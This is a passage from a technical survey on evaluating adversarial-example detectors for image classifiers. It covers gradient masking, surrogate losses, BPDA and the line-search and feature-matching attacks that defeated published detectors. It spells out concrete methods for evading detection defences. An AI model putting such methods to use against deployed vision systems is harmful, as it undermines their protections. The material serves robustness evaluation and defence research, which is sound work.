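| Inner attack | K at margin 2 | K at margin 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed steps, each lowering the margin by 0.8 | 3 | 13 |
| Unsigned steps towards the other class | 3 | 11 |
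| Unsigned steps away from the predicted class | 10 | about 22,000 |

The unsigned, untargeted count can also change when the boundary doesn't move. Multiplying both logits by 5 leaves every prediction, every distance and the signed count unchanged, but it raises the unsigned count from 10 to nearly 900 for the image with an original margin of 2.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how the scale of the logits affects an attack on a CIFAR-10 network. They ran 100 steps of signed PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and the attack was ineffective because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much more successful without changing any of the network's decisions.

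### What the count measures on real networks

The example helps explain why Yu and colleagues' untargeted count failed on CIFAR-10. They attribute the failure to clean images' saturated probabilities, meaning probabilities very close to 0 or 1. With their ImageNet cap of 1,000 steps, the linear attack above would run out of steps at a margin of about 6.9, where the classifier gives its answer a probability of 99.9%. Every image with a larger margin would get the same count. If more than a fifth of clean images reach the cap, a detector with a 20% false positive rate must set its threshold at the cap, which no image's count can exceed. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the untargeted count alone caught no adversarial images from any of six adaptive attacks, even at that false positive rate.

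Tramèr and colleagues noticed that, at an L∞ limit of 0.1, attacks on the detector succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and more than 32% with a logit-margin loss. The two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other. They traced part of the problem to the published code, which had no sign step in either the attack used for the evaluation or the detector's inner attack. The detector's developers told them the omission was intentional.

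Omitting the sign matters because the size of the cross-entropy gradient varies widely. Tramèr and colleagues put it at 10⁻⁵ or lower when the classifier is confident, and as high as 1 when the top two classes are nearly tied. An unsigned step can therefore be 100,000 times as long for one image as for another. They thought the detector would probably have worked better with the sign, but left the test to readers. The linear example suggests that the untargeted count would gain far more from the sign than the targeted one, because the targeted gradient is large when the target class is unlikely.

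Even with the sign added, K would not be a reliable distance. A signed step can still work when the gradient is tiny, but not when the computer has rounded it to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports zero gradients in undefended networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. In two of these networks, trained on clear marks and blanks, the gradient at the first PGD step was exactly zero for all 500 filled bubbles tested.

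The cause was 32-bit arithmetic, in which the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Once the margin is a little over 100, the probability of the second class rounds to zero and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Mahmood and colleagues solved the problem with a loss based on logits. On an image with such a large margin, an inner attack that uses cross-entropy would stay where it started and use all its allowed steps, however close the boundary was.

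Even with a usable gradient, the step count depends on the attack's path. Some training methods use PGD step counts to find training images near the decision boundary and give them more weight. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, describe an image on which ordinary signed PGD stalled after about 14 steps and ran to its cap of 50, so the image looked robust. A version with momentum and an adjustable step size changed the image's class at about the point where the first had stalled. They also found that, with a cap of 10, the images that reached it included both safe and vulnerable ones. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) makes the same criticism of these counts.

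The distance an attack covers can be a much better measure of how far an image is from the boundary than the number of steps. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared the distances found by seven attacks with exact distances to the boundary on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Taken together, the attacks overestimated the distance by only 2% to 5% on average. So K's unreliability comes largely from counting steps and from using a single attack. The classifier's confidence or the inner attack's settings can therefore alter an image's count a great deal while its distance from the boundary changes little.

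### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence leaves adversarial examples in place but makes the gradient useless for finding them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) contrasts this with real robustness, where the decision boundary is farther from the image. When gradients are masked, the boundary may be as close as before, but the gradient no longer points towards it.

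One of Gomes's networks shows how misleading an attack's result can be. Gomes trained it on examples from FGSM, the one-step attack, and it was 71% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy rose to 88.5% under FGSM at an L∞ limit of 16/255, but fell to zero under PGD at the same limit and to 1% under an attack that uses no gradients from the network. The network had gradients where the attacks needed them, but a single straight step along them usually failed to produce an adversarial example. Gomes argues that gradient masking is a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it.

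*Obfuscated Gradients* distinguishes three forms of masking that a defence's design can cause. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical errors. Stochastic gradients vary with the defence's random choices. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long calculations. A step-counting detector can have all three, because the step count K is a whole number, the inner attack may aim for a random class, and it may run for hundreds of steps. The underlying classifier still has its ordinary gradients, so an attacker loses only the information about how to satisfy the detector.

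The same paper examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, seven of which relied on masking. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other in part.

### Why a missing gradient is not security

Some developers treat the lack of a gradient as a reason to trust a detector. Yu and colleagues describe their method as hard to fool through first-order optimisation, which means methods that follow gradients. This description is fair, and they acknowledge that an attacker might still get through. But being hard to fool with first-order methods doesn't imply that the detector is hard to evade with other methods.

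The conditions for joint success don't involve gradients. Any detector with a smooth score, however weak, can be changed to output only "accept" or "reject". Its gradient is then zero almost everywhere, yet it accepts exactly the same images as before. Anyone can easily remove a gradient this way, so its absence isn't evidence that a detector is strong. Tramèr and colleagues similarly argue that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

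The step count K is constant over whole regions, which can even help the attacker. An image that evades the detector usually has many neighbours that also evade it, so the attacker doesn't have to find one exact point. Tramèr and colleagues found such images for Yu and colleagues' detector without differentiating the step count.

In *Learning to Characterize Adversarial Subspaces*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) argue that adaptive attacks defeated earlier detectors because those detectors were differentiable, and that their own is harder to attack because its input is discrete. For each image, their detector finds the most similar images in a stored collection, comparing them by the classifier's internal features. A small neural network then uses the labels of these neighbours and their distances from the image to decide whether the image is adversarial.

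The test attack moved adversarial examples towards the nearest clean image of another class in feature space. Only 16% got past the new detector, while 72% and 80% got past two older ones. But this was a single, approximate attack that didn't use the new detector's score, and a better one might succeed much more often. The detector is also less discrete than claimed. The list of neighbours changes in jumps, but as long as it stays the same, the distances and the network's output vary smoothly with the image. An attacker should be able to use that gradient, which a step counter doesn't have.

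An earlier discrete defence had failed in this way. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A CIFAR-10 network with the encoding kept 50% accuracy against an attack its inventors had built for these codes, at an L∞ limit of 0.031. *Obfuscated Gradients* used BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function when computing gradients, and reduced the accuracy to zero. The inventors also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training without the encoding.

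A defence with non-smooth parts isn't necessarily weak, either. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, held up well against attacks that used gradients taken through the compression, but collapsed under black-box attacks and attacks with substitute gradients. Two others, designed to produce more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks.

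Marro and Lombardi offer an argument for attack-based detectors that doesn't rely on gradients. They assume that Counter-Attack, the defence from Marro's thesis, uses an inner attack that always finds an adversarial example within a distance ε if there is one. An attacker who changes a correctly classified image by ε or less can never evade this defence, because the original image is within ε of the altered one and the classifier gives it a different label. An attacker allowed larger changes has to find a misclassified image for which the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within ε. They prove that in the worst case this belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than attacking an ordinary classifier.

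The guarantee has serious drawbacks. The exact inner attack may take far too long on a large network, and the detector rejects every clean image within ε of the boundary. Gomes found that PGD at 8/255 reduced three normally trained CIFAR-10 networks to zero accuracy. With ε set to 8/255, Counter-Attack would therefore reject every test image those networks classify correctly.

Practical detectors run PGD or a similar attack, so they lose much of the guarantee. A successful inner attack shows that the boundary is near, but the boundary may also be near when the attack fails. An attacker can look for images on which the inner attack stalls, for example because the classifier's probabilities have saturated. A detector that rejects only low step counts will accept these images.

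## Replacing the step count with a differentiable loss

The surrogate losses for the step count K that need the least compute use only the classifier's logits, while those that approximate K most closely run the detector's inner attack at every step of the evaluator's own attack.

### The logit margin

The simplest choice is the logit margin of the wrong class that the attacker wants, which takes one forward and one backward pass to compute and differentiate. In the linear example, K rises with the margin for all three inner attacks, so an attacker who controls the margin also controls the count. Evading A2D takes a high margin, while the detector of Yu and colleagues accepts only a limited range of margins. A suitable penalty for keeping the margin m within that range is

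max(0, m_low − m(x′)) + max(0, m(x′) − m_high)

The evaluator can find the two limits by running the real detector on images with different margins. The penalty is zero between these limits, so the attack can optimize its other objectives there.

Tramèr and colleagues used a loss of this kind against a related detector, which checks how much the logits change when noise is added. They chose a clean image of another class and minimised the squared distance between its logits and those of the altered image. The altered image then looked neither unusually confident nor unusually close to the boundary. The detector's developers had reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255. It caught 17% of the new examples with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the attack also averaged its loss over random noise, the detector caught none.

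A margin is a good surrogate only if it ranks images in roughly the same order as the detector does. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo et al., 2024) compared logit margins with estimated L∞ distances to the decision boundary on 32 networks, using 10,000 test images for each. On 30 of the networks, the Kendall rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the two measures put 84% to 93% of image pairs in the same order. On the other two, it was 0.43 and 0.28. At 0.28, the measures agree on 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

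All 32 networks were trained to be robust, and Ngnawé and colleagues left deliberately crafted inputs to future work. An attack may push images towards regions where the surrogate and the detector disagree. An evaluator should therefore compare the margin with the real K on images the attack produces, as well as on clean ones.

The margin's gradient also jumps whenever a different class becomes the runner-up. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) found these jumps disruptive when training networks to keep images far from the boundary. It replaced the highest competing logit with a smooth approximation, log Σ exp(Z_j), where the sum is over the competing classes. This lowers the margin by at most the logarithm of the number of competitors, about 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. With 1,000 classes, the error could exceed the range of margins the detector accepts.

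### An estimated distance

Two images with the same margin can lie at different distances from the boundary if the logits change faster around one of them. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives a first-order estimate of the L2 distance between an image of class a and the boundary with class b:

d(x) ≈ ( Z(x)_a − Z(x)_b ) / ‖∇Z(x)_a − ∇Z(x)_b‖₂

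For L∞ distance, the denominator becomes the sum of absolute values, as in the linear example. To use this estimate as a loss, the attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which takes an extra backward pass. That pass may gain nothing, because the logits of a ReLU network are linear within each small region of image space. The denominator is constant there, so the gradient of the estimate points in the same direction as the gradient of the margin. Ding and colleagues also warn that such local estimates are often inaccurate.

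A more accurate method searches for the nearest boundary point b. The gradient of the L2 distance is then (x − b)/‖x − b‖₂, a unit vector pointing away from b, which the attacker can compute without differentiating the search. Ding and colleagues proved a similar result for the network's weights. They approximated the nearest point by running PGD and then bisecting along the direction PGD found.

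This method needs a new search at every step of the attack, and its gradient is wrong if the search finds a boundary point that isn't the nearest. Even an exact distance can be a poor surrogate for K. In the linear example, scaling up the logits raised the unsigned, untargeted count from 10 to nearly 900 without moving the boundary, so the margin is a better surrogate than distance for this kind of count.

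### One inner step ahead

Another option is to take one step of the inner attack and measure how close the result is to changing class. For an inner attack towards class c with step size α, the loss is

CE( h(x′ − α∇CE(h(x′), c)), c )

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and h gives the class probabilities. Because this uses the detector's own loss and step size, it reflects the tiny steps that a confident classifier causes. It costs about twice as much as the margin, or more if the attacker also differentiates the gradient inside the brackets.

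The loss can mislead because minimizing it pushes the step count towards one, whatever the detector's threshold. In the linear example, a detector that allows 11 unsigned steps towards the other class accepts an image with a margin of 10. Minimizing the look-ahead loss still moves that image towards the boundary, and a single step is enough to reach the other class only once the margin falls to about 0.66. By then the image may fail a noise test that it would have passed at a margin of 10.

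### The whole inner attack

An attacker can avoid this mismatch by using the detector's actual threshold. Suppose a detector accepts images whose answer changes within T inner steps. Let m(xₙ) be the margin of the originally predicted class after n steps, and define

M_T(x′) = min { m(xₙ) : n ≤ T }

M_T is negative when the inner attack succeeds within T steps and positive when it doesn't, ignoring exact ties. An attacker lowers M_T to evade a detector that rejects high counts and raises it to evade one that rejects low counts. Unlike K, M_T measures how close the inner attack came to succeeding.

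To differentiate M_T fully, the attacker unrolls the inner attack and backpropagates through all its steps. The benefit depends on whether the inner attack uses the sign of the gradient. A signed step adds a fixed amount to each pixel value, and a small change to x′ usually leaves every sign unchanged, so every later xₙ moves by the same amount as x′, apart from clipping to the valid range of pixel values. Full unrolling therefore returns the gradient of the margin at xₙ, which the attacker could have obtained with much less computation by running the inner attack, stopping at xₙ and differentiating only the classifier. Either way, the gradient contains no information about how a larger change to x′ would alter the path.

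When the steps are unsigned, each one multiplies the gradient by the matrix I − αH, where H contains the second derivatives of the inner attack's loss. If this matrix shrinks the gradient by 5% per step in some direction, only 0.0035% remains after 200 steps. If it enlarges the gradient by 5% per step, the gradient becomes about 17,000 times as large. These are the vanishing and exploding gradients that Croce and colleagues warn about.

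Memory is another obstacle, because ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives an example from purifiers, defences that try to clean an image before classifying it: tracking five denoising steps of a 2 GB model took up to 25 GB. Gradient checkpointing uses less memory because it stores only some of the results and recomputes the others. Du and Hill (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, used it to compute exact gradients through long purification processes and found weaknesses that attacks with approximate gradients had missed.

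An attack that uses exact gradients still needs enough steps. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on images of web pages, with exact gradients through every denoising step. When the evaluators continued the attack to 180 iterations and added a restart, accuracy fell by another 2.5 percentage points for one purifier and 15 for another. *ADBM* (2024) similarly criticises earlier tests of the purifier DiffPure, one of which used the full gradient but too few iterations or too few samples of the defence's random noise.

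### BPDA

BPDA runs the real component on the forward pass and a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. If a defence computes f(g(x)) and g returns an image close to x, the simplest stand-in is the identity function. The attacker computes g(x), takes the classifier's gradient there and applies it to x. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the real component has to stay in the forward pass, because using the stand-in on both passes made attacks many times less effective or completely ineffective. BPDA also tends to need more iterations because each step is slightly wrong.

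The identity is less reliable when g is a long optimisation. Croce and colleagues re-examined a purifier whose developers had reported 69.7% accuracy under an attack that used the identity. The purifier consisted of ordinary network evaluations, so BPDA was unnecessary. With the true gradient, averaged over 200 noise samples, accuracy fell to 33.7%. The attacks may also have differed in other ways, so the gradient may not explain the whole drop.

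They also found two useful compromises for defences that are hard to differentiate:

- **Use the intermediate images.** Against one purifier, they averaged the classifier's gradients over the images produced along the way, instead of using only the final one. This was the attack that reduced the slowest defence's accuracy to 3.7%.
- **Shorten the inner loop.** One defence runs 20 steps of PGD on every input, much like a step counter. Croce and colleagues crafted examples against a five-step version using BPDA, then tested them on the full defence. Its accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 65.9% on examples made against the plain classifier.

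Some evaluations still rely on the identity alone. *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses it to test a purifier that involves projection and iterative optimisation, and runs up to 200 attack steps to compensate for the approximate gradient. Extra steps help with random errors, but they can't correct a gradient that consistently points the wrong way.

The identity function can't stand in for a step counter, which takes an image and returns a whole number, so the attacker has to choose another function, such as the margin or an estimated distance. For a detector that rejects an image when its step count K exceeds T, the penalty could be max(0, K − T), with the real K on the forward pass and the margin's gradient in place of K's on the backward pass. The penalty would then be zero once the detector accepted the image. Each step of the outer attack requires one run of the inner attack, and the method works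 only as well as the margin tracks K.

Tramèr and colleagues warn against treating BPDA as a general way to optimise through non-differentiable functions, because the loss must already be almost differentiable. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers on the 0 to 255 scale meets this condition. The output never differs from the input by more than half a level, so the identity function's gradient is right on average even though the true gradient is zero. A step count may stay the same through a large change in the image and then jump because the inner attack takes a different path, so no smooth function follows it as closely as the identity follows rounding.

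### The four-term loss of Yu and colleagues

Yu and colleagues combined several of these ideas to attack their own detector. The attack is targeted at a wrong class t, and it minimises

L* = λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

Writing δ_c for the gradient ∇CE(h(x′), c), the four terms are:

- **Fool the classifier.** L₁ = CE(h(x′), p_adv), where p_adv is the clean image's list of probabilities with those of the true class and class t swapped. Aiming for a probability of 1 would make the classifier overconfident and increase the change under noise.
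- **Survive noise.** L₂ = E‖h(x′) − h(x′ + η)‖₁, averaged over random noise η.
- **Be one step from any chosen class.** L₃ = E[ CE(h(x′ − αδ_c), c) ], averaged over random classes c other than t.
- **Be one step from leaving class t.** L₄ = −CE(h(x′ + αδ_t), t).

L₃ and L₄ replace the targeted count K_t and the untargeted count K_u, respectively. Yu and colleagues used BPDA for their gradients. They tested 1,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 0.1, about three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. They optimised with Adam, which adjusts the step for each pixel value according to the recent size of its gradient. They ran 50 steps with λ = 2 on ImageNet and 200 steps with λ = 3 on CIFAR-10, choosing λ so that nearly every attack fooled the classifier. They also tried replacing cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss.

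The next table gives detection rates at a 20% false positive rate. It leaves out the untargeted count, which detected at most 15.4% of examples on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and loss | Learning rate | Noise test alone | Targeted count alone | Whole detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, cross-entropy | 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| | 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| | 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |
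| ImageNet, margin | 0.01 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 68.8% |
| | 0.03 | 10.3% | 80.0% | 71.8% |
| | 0.1 | 6.8% | 88.2% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 0.001 | 100.0% | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| | 0.01 | 99.1% | 5.0% | 98.4% |
| | 0.1 | 79.2% | 34.6% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, margin | 0.001 | 42.2% | 9.8% | 37.4% |
| | 0.01 | 3.3% | 78.6% | 48.1% |
| | 0.1 | 1.2% | 97.1% | 74.0% |

The whole detector sometimes catches fewer adversarial examples than one of its tests does alone. The detector may reject 20% of clean images across all three tests combined, so each test needs a looser threshold than it would alone.

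In its worst case, the detector caught 49.0% of attacks on ImageNet and 37.4% on CIFAR-10. Under a similar attack, Feature Squeezing's worst cases were 0.0% on ImageNet and 7.4% on CIFAR-10. Each figure is for the single attack setting that worked best. An attacker who tried several learning rates on each image would succeed at least as often, because only one has to work. Yu and colleagues don't report the detection rate against such an attacker.

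The learning rate largely determines which test catches the attack. Adam's first step moves most pixel values by about the learning rate. At 0.1 they can reach the limit in one step, while at 0.001 they need around 100. With small steps, the attack stops before it has reduced the change under noise enough to pass the noise test. Larger steps move the image far enough into the predicted class's region to resist noise, but it then takes too many inner steps to move it back out, so the step-count test catches it.

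Yu and colleagues concluded that an image that passes one of the two tests must fail the other, citing a plot of the loss terms during the ImageNet attack. L₂ rose, then returned to its starting level by step 50, but L₃ never became low enough. The plot shows that the attack didn't find images that pass both tests with this loss, which isn't evidence that there are none. Tramèr and colleagues later found such images by another method.

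### Why the four-term attack was weak

Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that any optimiser could minimise all four terms at once. The input must resist noise and also be one step from another class, and these goals conflict. Only L₁ has its own weight, and they suspected that it would dominate the other terms. The difference in scale adds to the problem, because L₂ compares two lists of probabilities and cannot exceed 2, while the cross-entropy terms have no upper limit.

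An experiment in Yu and colleagues' appendix suggests that the balance was indeed poor. They repeated the ImageNet attack with only L₁ and L₂, leaving out both step-count terms. These are the lowest detection rates across the three learning rates, again at a 20% false positive rate:

| Loss used to fool the classifier | L₁ and L₂ only, without λ | All four terms |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 69.5% | 49.0% |
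| Margin | 51.2% | 68.8% |

The step-count terms improved the cross-entropy attack by about 20 percentage points but weakened the margin attack by about 18. Yu and colleagues compared only the worst cases overall, 51.2% and 49.0%, and said their four-term attack might be the best possible first-order attack. The opposite effects on the two losses suggest that the attack needed better weights.

BPDA itself seems to have been a smaller problem. Yu and colleagues also tried differentiating exactly through the single inner step in L₃ and L₄. With the exact gradient, the lowest detection rate on ImageNet was 53.6%, slightly worse for the attacker than with BPDA, and the average time per image rose from 14 to 31 seconds. The exact gradient did help the margin version at the lowest learning rate.

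Tramèr and colleagues also took the gap between success rates of 8.5% with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss as a warning that something was wrong with the attack, and attributed it to the missing sign step. However, those rates match Yu and colleagues' results for oblivious attacks, in which the detector caught 91.5% and 67.8% of examples at a 10% false positive rate. The rates don't measure the four-term attack, where cross-entropy did better than the margin loss on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues state that all their attacks used Adam, which compensates for much of the variation in gradient size, so the missing sign may explain less of the gap than Tramèr and colleagues suggest. Tramèr and colleagues' broader suspicion that something was wrong still holds for the adaptive attack, because the lowest detection rates for the two losses differed by 20 percentage points on ImageNet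 and 29 on CIFAR-10.

### Consistent losses

An attack with the wrong objective can fail even with a perfect optimiser. A loss is consistent if improving it always brings joint success closer. In particular, if any image succeeds, the image with the best possible loss must also succeed. Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations used losses without this property.

Minimising the sum of two sensible loss terms can miss images that pass both tests. Suppose an image is already in the wrong class with margin m, and its change under noise is Δ = 2e⁻ᵐ. The noise test accepts Δ up to 0.3, which requires a margin of at least 1.9, and the step count is acceptable up to a margin of 10. If the attacker uses m as the surrogate for the step count and minimises Δ + m, the minimum is at m = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, where Δ = 1. The detector rejects that image, although it would accept any with a margin between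 1.9 and 10. More steps or restarts would only find the same minimum more precisely.

Here, multiplying the noise term by 4 would fix the attack by moving the minimum to a margin of about 2.1, but the right weight depends on the image and the network. The range penalty described earlier avoids the problem because it is zero for every margin from 1.9 to 10 and positive elsewhere.

Tramèr and colleagues describe a real defence that has a separate detector for each class. After the classifier picks a class, only that class's detector determines whether the image is accepted. The developers tested it with an attack that first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. If the classifier labelled the image "frog", the attack could use its whole perturbation budget to raise the "ship" detector's score, which had no effect on whether the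 image was accepted.

The revised attack chose one wrong class t in advance. It raised t's logit margin until it passed a small threshold, then raised the score of t's detector. It repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. At a 5% false positive rate on CIFAR-10, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

For a detector with a noise test and a limit of T inner steps, one consistent loss to minimise is

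max( a·[Z(x′)_y − maxⱼ≠y Z(x′)ⱼ], b·[Δ(x′) − φ], c·M_T(x′) )

where φ is the noise threshold and a, b and c are positive constants. Ties aside, the loss is at or below zero only when the classifier is wrong and both tests accept the image. PGD's projection enforces the distance limit. The constants affect the path that the attack takes, but they can't make a failed attack look like a success, as the weights in a sum can.

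A consistent loss can still be hard to optimise. For example, a loss that is 0 for joint success and 1 otherwise is consistent but has no useful gradient. The maximum above has a useful gradient wherever its largest term does, but the optimiser follows only that term at each step and may switch back and forth between terms.

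## Attacks that do not differentiate the detector

An attacker can leave the detector out of the loss, generate candidate images by attacking only the classifier, and then run the real detector on each image to find those it does not flag. Tramèr and colleagues broke the detector of Yu and colleagues this way instead of trying to fix the four-term loss.

### Searching the line back to the original image

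The attack begins with 100 steps of signed PGD, which produce an adversarial example x′ deep inside the wrong class. This image resists noise, but the inner attack usually needs too many steps to change its class. Tramèr and colleagues then look at the images on the straight line between x′ and the original x:

x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x

The point x_α is the original image x at α = 0 and x′ at α = 1. Every point on the line between them is within the distance limit, because x′ is within it and x_α is α times as far from x as x′ is. Only the label and the detector's two criteria remain to be checked.

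As α rises from 0, the image eventually crosses the decision boundary. Just past the boundary, it fails the noise test, and much farther along, it fails the step-count test. Let α_N be the value from which the image passes the noise test, and α_K the value up to which it passes the step-count test. If α_N ≤ α_K, any α from α_N to α_K gives an image that passes both tests, so the attack succeeds.

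Such a gap is likely. The detector has to accept most clean images, so images at some depth inside their class must pass both tests. The line covers every depth from zero to that of x′, so it will cross the acceptable range if the wrong class looks roughly like the right one near its boundary.

The ImageNet settings also leave a wide range of suitable distances from the boundary. Noise at σ = 0.1 moves an image only about 0.1 towards a flat boundary, so an image 0.3 past it would rarely change back. The inner attack can change each pixel value by 0.03. If the weights that define the boundary follow a bell curve, this is enough to cross a boundary about 9 away, which is 30 times as far as 0.3. The threshold on the number of steps narrows the range and real boundaries curve, so an individual line may still have no gap.

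### The direction of the binary search

Tramèr and colleagues first tried 1,000 values of α for each image, which sometimes failed where a finer search succeeded. They attributed these failures to some images needing an α below 10⁻⁴, but they probably meant that the range of α that works can be narrower than 10⁻⁴. At their limit of 0.1, an α below 10⁻⁴ would change each pixel value by less than 0.00001, which would hardly ever alter the classifier's answer.

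They therefore switched to a binary search. It keeps an interval from α_low to α_high, at first 0 to 1, and tests the midpoint α_mid. Since α increases towards x′, the updates should be:

- **Correct label.** The image has not crossed the boundary, so set α_low = α_mid.
- **Wrong label, only the noise test fails.** The image is too close to the boundary, so set α_low = α_mid.
- **Wrong label, only the step count fails.** The image is too deep, so set α_high = α_mid.
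- **Wrong label, both tests pass.** The attack has succeeded.
- **Wrong label, both tests fail.** Generate a new x′ and start again.

The published description appears to swap two of these updates. It sets α_low = α_mid when the image is too far from the boundary, and α_high = α_mid when it is too close. With the original at α = 0, an image already too far from the boundary would move farther away at every step. The search would work only if the first midpoint passed, so the attack's near-total success suggests that the mistake is in the text, not the experiments. Anyone reimplementing the attack should use the rule above.

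The published description also includes no label check during the search. Without one, the search can stop at an image that passes both tests because it is still close to the clean original and has the correct label.

Restarting when both tests fail makes sense if resistance to noise and the step count both rise steadily along the line. An image that fails both tests then lies before α_N and beyond α_K, so no point on that line can pass both. A new random start for PGD or a different target class gives another line to search.

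Binary search is less reliable on the real tests because the line may pass through a third class, the noise test draws new noise each time, and the targeted count aims for a random class. One unlucky result can make the search discard the half that contains the answer. Repeating the tests on images near a threshold can help, as can trying a coarse grid when the binary search finds nothing. The evaluator should also rerun the detector on the final image with new random draws before counting it as a success.

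### What the search costs

If the range of α that works is 0.0001 wide, an evenly spaced grid needs about 10,000 points to be sure of hitting it. The binary search needs at most 14 midpoints, because 14 halvings shrink the interval to about 0.00006.

Every point requires a full run of the detector, including its inner attacks. Based on Yu and colleagues' ImageNet timings, the three tests together take about 1.3 seconds on a PGD example. At that speed, 14 runs take 18 seconds and 10,000 take about three and a half hours.

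The next table shows the steps of a search, using invented numbers. The detector accepts an input if its change under noise is at most 0.30 and its step count is at most 6.

| α_mid | Label | Change under noise | Steps | Result | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Wrong | 0.02 | 15 | Too deep | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Correct | 0.21 | 5 | Not yet adversarial | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | Wrong | 0.95 | 2 | Too close to the boundary | 0.375 to 0.5 |
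| 0.4375 | Wrong | 0.08 | 9 | Too deep | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 0.40625 | Wrong | 0.24 | 5 | Success | – |

The image at α = 0.25 passes both tests, so a search that ignored the label would have stopped there and reported a false success. If x′ changed some pixel values by the full limit of 0.1, the final image changes them by about 0.041.

### The result

The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images. (In the shorter conference version, Tramèr and colleagues give "below 1%" for both datasets.) They used the threat model of the original evaluation, whose lowest detection rates were much higher:

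| Dataset | Yu and colleagues, 20% false positives | Yu and colleagues, 10% false positives | Line search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 49.0% | 26.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.4% | 18.7% | 0% |

A detection rate of zero is lower than the false positive rate, so the detector was more likely to reject a clean image than one of these adversarial images. For almost every input, the line search found an adversarial image that meets both criteria, which Yu and colleagues had argued was impossible. The trade-off they measured exists, but it leaves a middle range where an image passes both tests.

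Tramèr and colleagues give no result for the smaller L∞ limit of 0.03. At that limit, the lowest detection rate Yu and colleagues reported on ImageNet was 57.1%, at a 20% false positive rate. The attack might do worse there because PGD cannot push x′ as deep. An evaluator can get a first indication of how well it would do by recording α in the attacks at the larger limit, since any success with α at or below 0.3 already falls within 0.03.

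Tramèr and colleagues attribute their attack's success mainly to its simplicity, which lets them tell why it fails when it does. If a line yields no successful adversarial example, the evaluator can plot the label, the change under noise and the step count against α to see which condition is blocking the attack. By contrast, a failed run of the four-term loss could have many causes.

### Imitating a natural image

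The line search tries to find an acceptable depth. Feature matching borrows one from a natural image that the detector already accepts. The attacker picks a clean image x* from another class and minimises

‖φ(x′) − φ(x*)‖²

within the distance limit, where φ(x) is the output of one of the classifier's layers, often the logits. To the later layers, the altered image then looks like an ordinary member of the wrong class. The attack needs the classifier's gradients but none from the detector.

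Its best-documented success is against the logit-based noise test from the previous section. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, reasoned that attackers tune an adversarial change so closely to one image that noise partly undoes it, and the logits drift back towards the true class. For the predicted class y and every other class i, their detector computes

S_i = [ Z(x)_y − Z(x)_i ] − E[ Z(x + η)_y − Z(x + η)_i ]

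S_i is the lead that class y has over class i, minus its average lead when random noise η is added. The detector standardises S_i with the mean and standard deviation for each pair of classes on clean data. It rejects the image if any standardised score reaches its threshold, and can then predict that the true label is the class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most.

Roth and colleagues reported that the test caught 99% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255 and a false positive rate below 1%. On ImageNet it also caught 99%, with perturbations limited to 2/255 and a false positive rate of 1%. They also reported that an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it.

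Tramèr and colleagues explained why standard attacks trigger this test by looking at the two parts of S_i separately. Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | S_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Minimal change (Carlini-Wagner) | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |

The PGD example keeps its label under noise more securely than the natural image does, but it has the highest score because its lead starts much larger and falls further when noise is added. Averaging the ordinary PGD loss over noise doesn't solve this, because the attack still raises the noise-free lead far above its natural level.

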